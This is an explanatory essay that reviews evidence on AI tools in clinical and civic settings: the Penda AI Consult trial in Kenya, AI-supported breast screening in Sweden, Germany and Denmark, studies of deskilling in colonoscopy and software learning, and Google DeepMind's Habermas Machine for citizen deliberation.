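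The randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues began four days after that study ended and ran until 16 July 2025. It enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 Penda clinics. Of the 103 clinical officers who treated them, 52 had AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits to develop the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. The trial gave clinicians no added incentives to follow the tool's advice.

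Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 of the consultations. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. On more specific measures of care, the researchers found no significant difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, whether clinicians prescribed malaria drugs without a positive test, or how clinicians managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements. But the general ratings may also have risen partly because the notes were fuller.

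The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis or a death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The raw rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the estimated odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

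The likeliest reason is that the two groups worked in different clinics. The researchers randomized clinicians rather than patients, and the clinicians with AI Consult happened to see far more of the patients at some sites. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where the AI group was concentrated, the AI group will have more failures even if the tool helps everywhere. Invented numbers show how:

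| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (sicker patients) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B (healthier patients) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

In this example, the AI reduces failures at both clinics, yet the combined failure rate is higher with the AI. The adjusted analysis compares like with like by allowing each clinic and clinician a different underlying failure rate. In the actual trial, estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but they agree partly because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

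Adjustment is appropriate in a trial of this design, but an effect that appears only after adjustment deserves less confidence than one that also appears in the raw counts, and the interval here is consistent with no effect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted estimate, and readers could easily take it to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had their treatment fail, when slightly more did.

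The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Better decisions might do little to improve measured outcomes, for several reasons. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as the co-author Alastair Denniston points out in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The 2025 raters found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the calls felt no better. Most of what the raters counted as errors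 evidently doesn't keep people ill for a week. Some errors, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, may matter later, and a 14-day trial would not detect that.

Another reason may be that Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which left them less to gain than clinicians elsewhere. Some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult during the earlier rollout, and anything they learned from it would narrow the gap between the groups. Clinicians also followed only part of the advice.

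The benefit to a single patient can be large. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert flagged the child's raised heart rate, and Njeri listened to his chest and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect, which Njeri said she would have missed on any other day. If such cases are rare, they will barely affect the results of a trial that counts treatment failures among 9,000 patients, but they may be among the best reasons to run the tool, which costs about four US cents per patient.

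### What clinicians did with 1,000 red warnings

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel judged the clinician's decision to be justified in only 284 cases. It is easy to read this as a verdict on overrides alone, as if clinicians had rejected good advice 716 times. The paper defines the measure as whether the decision "to adhere or not adhere" was clinically justified, so it covers every warning, including those that clinicians followed. The counts in the paper's flow diagram show how the judgments divide:

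| Clinician's response | Warnings | Panel judged the response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 (8%) |

In 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinician took only some of the advice. In another 214, the clinician rejected it outright.

These clinicians could override the AI and often did, so they were not simply approving its advice. They did much less well on a stricter test of control, which is whether people override the AI mostly when it is wrong. They rejected 17 of the 42 unsound warnings (40%) and 206 of the 918 sound ones (22%), so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But because sound warnings were so much more common, about nine in ten rejections went against good advice. This is the result we would expect from the laboratory arithmetic on overriding an accurate AI.

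The panel may have been too harsh on clinicians, because its members judged from documents, while the clinician had seen the patient and knew which drugs the pharmacy stocked. In the survey for the 2025 study, one clinician complained of red warnings about injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. The panel's judgments of the clinician also follow its judgments of the advice so closely that it may have given little credit for partial compliance, such as ordering one of two recommended tests. Still, local knowledge seems unlikely to explain most of the 206 rejections of advice that experienced Kenyan doctors considered sound.

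The review cannot show whether the tool made clinicians careless, because it covers only cases where the model raised an alarm. To test this, researchers would have to examine visits where the model gave a green tick but missed a mistake, and ask whether clinicians without the tool would have caught more such mistakes.

Penda's experience in early 2025 suggests that coaching and peer ranking could raise compliance. On these figures, patients would probably gain, because clinicians would act on hundreds more sound warnings for every few dozen unsound ones. But clinicians who learn to clear every red warning will also clear the unsound ones. In the trial, clinicians fully followed nine of those 42 unsound warnings and partly followed 16. A clinic that pushes for compliance therefore needs another way to find the model's mistakes, such as having doctors with no compliance target regularly review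 a sample of warnings.

AI Consult can serve more patients without extra reviewers because the clinician already in the room handles the warnings, but it may take more of that clinician's time. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. If the longer visits are typical of a clinic that requires a response to every warning, a network expanding the tool would need more clinicians for the same number of patients.

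### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every breast-screening mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, found that the second reader detects about 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. The great majority of women screened have no cancer, so most second readings only confirm that a normal image is normal.

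Their paper gives early results from the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested whether AI could direct the second reader to the images where a second reading is most useful. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score.

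| Risk score | Share of examinations | Radiologists | What the AI showed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | About 70% | One | The score |
| 8–9 | About 20% | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | About 10% | Two | The score and marks, with a flag on the riskiest 1% of all examinations |

Radiologists could see the score from the start but read each image before turning on the marks. They were instructed to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Otherwise they decided for themselves, and they could refer any image they were unsure about to a meeting where two colleagues decided together. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. When the software failed to process an examination, which happened 342 times, two radiologists read it in the usual way.

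Under this design, one radiologist reads 90 of every 100 examinations and two read the other ten, so radiologists make 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report an actual cut of 44%. An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women had found that cancer detection remained above a preset minimum. The trial could have stopped at that point if detection had fallen below it.

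Data on the main outcome, interval cancers, took two more years to collect. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening, so they include those that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

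| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which for the AI group is 338 out of 420. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared. Screening with AI took 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and raised hardly any more false alarms.

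Its effect on interval cancers is less certain than some coverage suggested. For example, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states a reduction as fact. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly ruled it out.

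The sensitivity figure also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should produce two groups with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would have been found in a later screening round or would never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, but finding the first early is the purpose of screening, while finding the second, known as overdiagnosis, leads to treatment the woman didn't need.

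Hernström and colleagues found, somewhat reassuringly, that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. About half of the extra in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, were high-grade, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. But as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

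MASAI removed one reader from most examinations and gave the remaining readers a risk score and marks. Fewer readers would not be expected to find more cancers on their own, so the gain presumably came from the score and marks, and it more than made up for any cancers the missing second readers would have caught. The results therefore don't show that a programme could safely drop the second reader and use the AI only for sorting.

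A single reader is also more exposed to the AI's mistakes. If the software gives a cancer a low score, only one person reads the image, and the score gives that person a reason to expect nothing. Sánchez describes a British experiment in which ten screening readers examined 60 cases. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In another experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Even the most experienced were 82% accurate when the suggestion was right and 46% accurate when it was wrong. Both test sets contained far more AI errors than radiologists meet in practice, so the experiments show that these errors can mislead readers, but not how often they cause harm. In MASAI, where AI errors occurred at their natural rate, the benefits outweighed the harm.

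### The German study and routine use

MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists who read at a single site. PRAIM, a study within the German screening programme, was much broader. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

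The German arrangement kept both radiologists. A program from the company Vara, whose staff helped to write the paper, labelled the least suspicious examinations, 57% of the total, "normal". If a radiologist judged an image unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious, the program showed an alert, which the researchers call a safety net, and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert. It appeared only after the radiologist had reached a judgment, so it could not influence the initial reading.

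After statistical adjustment, screening with AI detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 18%. The rate of recall for further tests was about the same. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant, so overdiagnosis is at least as much of a concern here as in MASAI.

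PRAIM was not randomized, and its results depend more on adjustment than those of the Nairobi trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some chose after seeing the "normal" label. They read the easy cases with the AI and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a convenient zoom function. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan. In the raw data, radiologists recalled more women with AI than without it (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4), but after adjustment the recall rate was slightly lower with AI. Further checks supported the adjusted figures, and a randomized trial in Sweden also found higher detection with AI, so PRAIM's finding of higher detection is believable, though the exact size of the increase is less certain.

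The study is more informative about where human attention is most useful. The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. Among the 154,891 examinations labelled normal, radiologists in the AI group found only 20 cancers, and they recalled 1,905 women to find them. At the median reading time of 16 seconds, reading all these examinations once takes nearly 700 hours, or roughly 34 hours per cancer found. The safety-net alerts took well under an hour of reading per cancer.

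Screening programmes may be tempted by figures like these to stop reading the "normal" group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated the effect of having no radiologist read those examinations. Detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and the amount of reading would have fallen by more than half.

That calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found in the "normal" group. Radiologists who knew the label and spent a few seconds on each image may have missed others. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had also classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The difference may be due to chance, since there were so few cancers, or to radiologists choosing which images to read with AI. Automation bias would also produce such a difference. Follow-up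 data on interval cancers should help settle the question.

Evidence from routine use is more limited. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises results from Denmark's screening programme, where detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6%, and the reading workload fell by 34%. The false-positive results are better than MASAI's, but the comparison wasn't randomized, so other changes in the programme may have contributed. An expert panel nevertheless concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* in 2026 that AI-supported reading has a place in the future of breast screening.

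### Scaling by taking people away

The large savings in breast screening come from having fewer people look at the same image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* tests an arrangement that keeps both radiologists and so cannot reduce their initial reading. MASAI removed the second radiologist from about nine examinations in ten. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, tested AI as a replacement for one of the two radiologists on every examination. Its senior author, Fredrik Strand, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". Eisemann and colleagues modelled the remaining step, in which nobody looks at the low-risk images.

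MASAI supports only part of this progression. Jessie Gommers, first author of the final analysis, told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals, because the procedure still needs at least one radiologist. When screening goes from two readers to one, the remaining reader can still notice a cancer that the AI scored as low risk. Removing that reader would remove the last chance to catch it at screening, so MASAI's results do not show that screening without a reader is safe.

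Under risk-based triage, whoever sets the threshold between one reader and two also decides how much human attention each woman's image receives, rather than the radiologist reading the image. A radiologist who reads a low-scoring image can influence that choice only by referring doubtful cases to a meeting. The right threshold may differ between places. Transpara's scores are calibrated to put a tenth of examinations in the top group, but a different machine or population could shift the scores and send too many or too few images to double reading. Vara's program was updated ten times during PRAIM, and three of those updates changed the underlying AI models, so a threshold that once worked needs rechecking.

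Individual clinicians are badly placed to notice when an AI tool stops working. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of life-threatening reactions to infection. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors received the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see the overall error rate. In breast screening, radiologists who still read low-risk images can at least catch some of the AI's misses the same day. If nobody reads those images, the first sign of a problem would be a rise in interval cancers, which can take two years to appear.

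## Studies of whether people keep their skills

AI assistance can hide deskilling. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 80% of the growths in patients' bowels and an AI flags 90%. If their misses are unrelated and the doctor acts on every correct flag, together they miss 2%. If the doctor's own rate then falls to 60%, together they miss 4%. The doctor alone is now twice as likely to miss a growth, but the clinic's detection rate has fallen only from 98% to 96%, a change that an ordinary audit might not detect.

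In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are likely to lose skills when a process is automated. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where operators who had once controlled a process by hand now watched automatic controls and took over when these failed. Because watching gives them no practice, operators lose manual skills such as timing and are slow to recall knowledge they rarely use. Yet they take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may require the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

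The decline can also take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it by hand. Bainbridge noted a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A pilot program staffed by doctors who trained before AI has the same advantage.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy is useful for studying whether doctors lose skill because they can do it with or without AI and their performance has an accepted measure. The doctor, called an endoscopist, inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the live video. The accepted measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop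 bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. In a trial at these centres, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. The study compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

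Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but the study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues point out that more of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but the later patients were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. The reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases, so statistical adjustment can't rule out an effect from the change in patients. The researchers also had no data on how long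 doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. This could be regression to the mean, because an unusually high rate is often partly luck and the next one tends to be closer to the average.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that doctors achieved before they had AI, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. In an earlier randomized trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. A similar gain would have taken the Polish centres from 28.4% to about 34%. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less watchful that the AI could not make up for it. A simpler explanation is that the patients had fewer adenomas that winter, which would lower detection both with and without AI.

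Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may be less motivated and focused without it. Such a lapse of attention might pass quickly once they knew the AI was gone for good. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose that doctors shift their effort to tasks the AI does not do, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills doctors need when the AI fails. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their own findings hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

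### Three years in Yokohama

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline over a much longer period. From 2021 to 2023, a Japanese hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms. The analysis covers 53 endoscopists and 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without. A running score tracked whether doctors were finding adenomas more or less often than a set standard. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and those who started lower showed no significant change.

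The improvement doesn't show that the doctors learned from AI, because the study has no comparison group that gained three years' experience without it. The endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from one hospital, that none of the endoscopists were beginners, and that developers of the AI system were on the study team.

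In February 2026, Henry and East pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors without AI had found more of the dangerous growths, including invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. They suggested that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 invasive cancers found without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it.

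The reply also gives percentages, such as 4.6% against 3.0% for high-grade adenomas. These match the counts only as shares of all the growths found, and the AI group's share is lower partly because AI found more small growths. Each group had 2,356 patients, and the rate of high-grade adenomas per patient was nearly the same, but the gap in cancers remains. The reply argues that these cancers, which averaged two centimetres across, were too large for AI to have made much difference, and that the two groups probably differed in some unmeasured way. This is plausible, but it means that matching did not make the groups fully comparable. This problem affects the finding on skill less, because that finding is based on tracking examinations without AI over time.

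Henry and East's other objection applies to all these studies. They think a high detection rate predicts fewer cancers because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. An AI that points out tiny adenomas already on the screen can raise the rate without making the inspection more thorough, so the same rate may mean less protection for patients when a doctor reaches it with AI.

### A large study that cannot detect deskilling

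*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports a much larger study, run by the US Veterans Health Administration and covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. In it, 42 randomly selected facilities received AI devices and 97 others served as controls. Adenoma detection rose at the facilities with the devices and fell slightly at the others.

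| | Poland | Japan | US Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the main result measures | Unaided performance | Unaided performance | Performance with AI available |
| Compared with | The same doctors before AI | The same doctors over three years | Facilities without AI |
| Adenoma detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | Rose from 50.7% to 54.9% (controls: 51.8% to 51.1%) |

In the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues suspected that earlier trials had exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials worked both with and without it and may have become worse at working without it. That can't explain the gain in the American study, because the doctors at its control facilities had not received the devices.

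The study did not measure unaided skill, however, and it had no record of which examinations used the AI, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. About three-quarters of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. Dominitz compared the devices to back-up cameras in cars, which may make drivers more accident-prone without them but may also prevent accidents. The Veterans Health Administration, whose facilities perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year, has since decided to buy the devices for all of them, which removes the control group for any later comparison.

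Other evidence is thin and inconsistent. Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, while the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss in skill.

### Learning a task with AI

The bigger risk could be that newcomers never acquire the skill that experienced endoscopists already had when the AI arrived. An editorial on the Veterans study, which Calafiore (2026) describes in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their weaknesses until they had to work without it. The little direct evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI was associated with better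 quality measures in later work, but they studied only six endoscopists.

Experiments outside medicine give clearer evidence on learning, though they cover minutes rather than years. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

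The gap was widest on questions about debugging, a skill that developers need in order to catch an AI's mistakes. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How the developer used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
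| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three patterns preserved learning, in that scores were close to or above the average without AI. Whether developers tried to understand the code mattered more than whether they wrote it. But the groups were tiny, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn and might have scored well anyway.

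*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost access to it without warning for the last three. Others worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

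| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm because its screening left more weak participants in the AI group. Liu, Christian and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment screened everyone with a pretest taken without AI, and the gap in correct answers between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

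In that experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the group that never had AI. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, which makes it less likely that weaker participants had simply asked for more answers, but people who ask for answers may still be less motivated. Participants' pay did not depend on their scores, so they had less reason to persist than a professional would. The researchers tested them immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of work, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

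A fairer test randomly assigns people to different kinds of help. Liu, Christian and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, while a version designed to tutor them did less harm. This supports the idea that the form of help matters. AI Consult also leaves the first attempt to the person, and first-pass red warnings fell at Penda, perhaps because clinicians learned from it.

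### What might protect skill at scale

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended using them to teach general strategies. For hospitals, Van de Sande and colleagues similarly propose regular practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI.

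These ideas are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. *Is AI ruining our skills?*, in Nature, quotes a researcher who says there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The colonoscopy studies are an accidental and inconclusive test, because doctors in both Poland and Japan still did about half of their examinations without AI. Detection did not decline in Japan, but if the decline in Poland was real, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. A proper trial would randomly assign doctors either to use AI all the time or to have regular sessions without it, and would test everyone unaided at intervals.

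Separate audits of doctors' unaided performance are more practical for a large network than for a single clinic. An auditor would need roughly 800 unaided examinations from before a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28% to 22%, and 800 from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The Polish doctors averaged 34 unaided examinations each in the months after AI was introduced. The Veterans Health Administration could collect 2,400 a year by switching the AI off for 1% of its colonoscopies, which would be enough to detect a decline across the network but not to identify which doctors need help.

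If AI raises detection by about five percentage points, as the Veterans study suggests, about 120 of the 2,400 patients in those examinations would go home with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. Testing doctors on recorded examinations would avoid this, but people who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual.

An organisation would also have to make sure that people don't use AI during unaided work. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings. At the Polish centres, the AI switched off automatically, so the centres did not have to rely on their doctors' restraint.

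## Experiments with AI mediators in citizen deliberation

AI Consult and the breast-screening programs help professionals judge cases that usually have right answers, whereas citizens' assemblies deal with questions that don't. In an assembly, members of the public, selected at random to broadly represent the population, hear evidence, discuss a political issue and agree on recommendations. Nobody can score those recommendations for accuracy, so researchers studying AI in this setting ask whether participants endorse the result and whether the process treats them fairly.

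*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, reports that more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies have taken place worldwide. They are slow, expensive and hard to enlarge. In an hour of discussion, each person can speak for six minutes in a group of ten, but only 36 seconds in a group of a hundred. Organisers therefore split large groups into tables, but then someone has to combine the results of the separate discussions, which takes many hours and can lose minority views.

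The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma among broad participation, political equality and real deliberation. A referendum lets everyone take part and counts every vote equally, but voters need not discuss anything. An open online forum lets many people argue, but those with the most time or the best organisation can dominate it. An assembly achieves equality and deliberation only among its members. AI could ease the trilemma if it took over the work of combining views, which grows with the size of the group.

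### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system of language models for this purpose. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a "caucus mediator", which deals with each participant privately. The participants never talk to one another. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

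1. Each participant takes five minutes to write down an opinion, in 65 words on average.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that participant wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winning statements.
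5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of it. The system then produces revised statements, the participants rank them, and finally they choose between the best original and the best revision.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Suppose five people are discussing the voting age. Statement A would lower it to 16, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18.

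| Participants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | A | B | C |
| Carl and Dee | C | B | A |
| Eve | B | A | C |

B beats A by three to two because Carl, Dee and Eve prefer it, and it beats C by three to two because Ana, Ben and Eve prefer it. B therefore wins, even though only Eve ranks it first and a count of first choices would have put it last.

Pairwise comparisons can also form a cycle. In a group of nine, statement A might beat B by seven to two, B might beat C by six to three, and C might beat A by five to four. With three statements, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest victory, C's over A, so A wins.

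The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates, which a language model asked for 16 statements is likely to produce. Suppose the model wrote two almost identical versions of A, and Ana and Ben each ranked a different version first. C would win a count of first choices, but B would still win under the Schulze method.

Inaccurate predictions limit how fair the rule can be. If the second model wrongly predicts that Eve prefers A to B, A beats both rivals by three to two and wins the simulated election. Participants see only the winners, so they may never see B. Someone could ask for the compromise in a critique, but only if they think of it.

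### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, about 2,500 of whom supplied data to train the models. In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and offered them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

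This is a modest lead over motivated amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but its ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine's clearest advantage was speed. It wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

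The critiques improved the statements. Participants chose the revised version over the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have favoured the later text only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system produced some of the new statements without receiving them. Participants preferred the statements that took their critiques into account.

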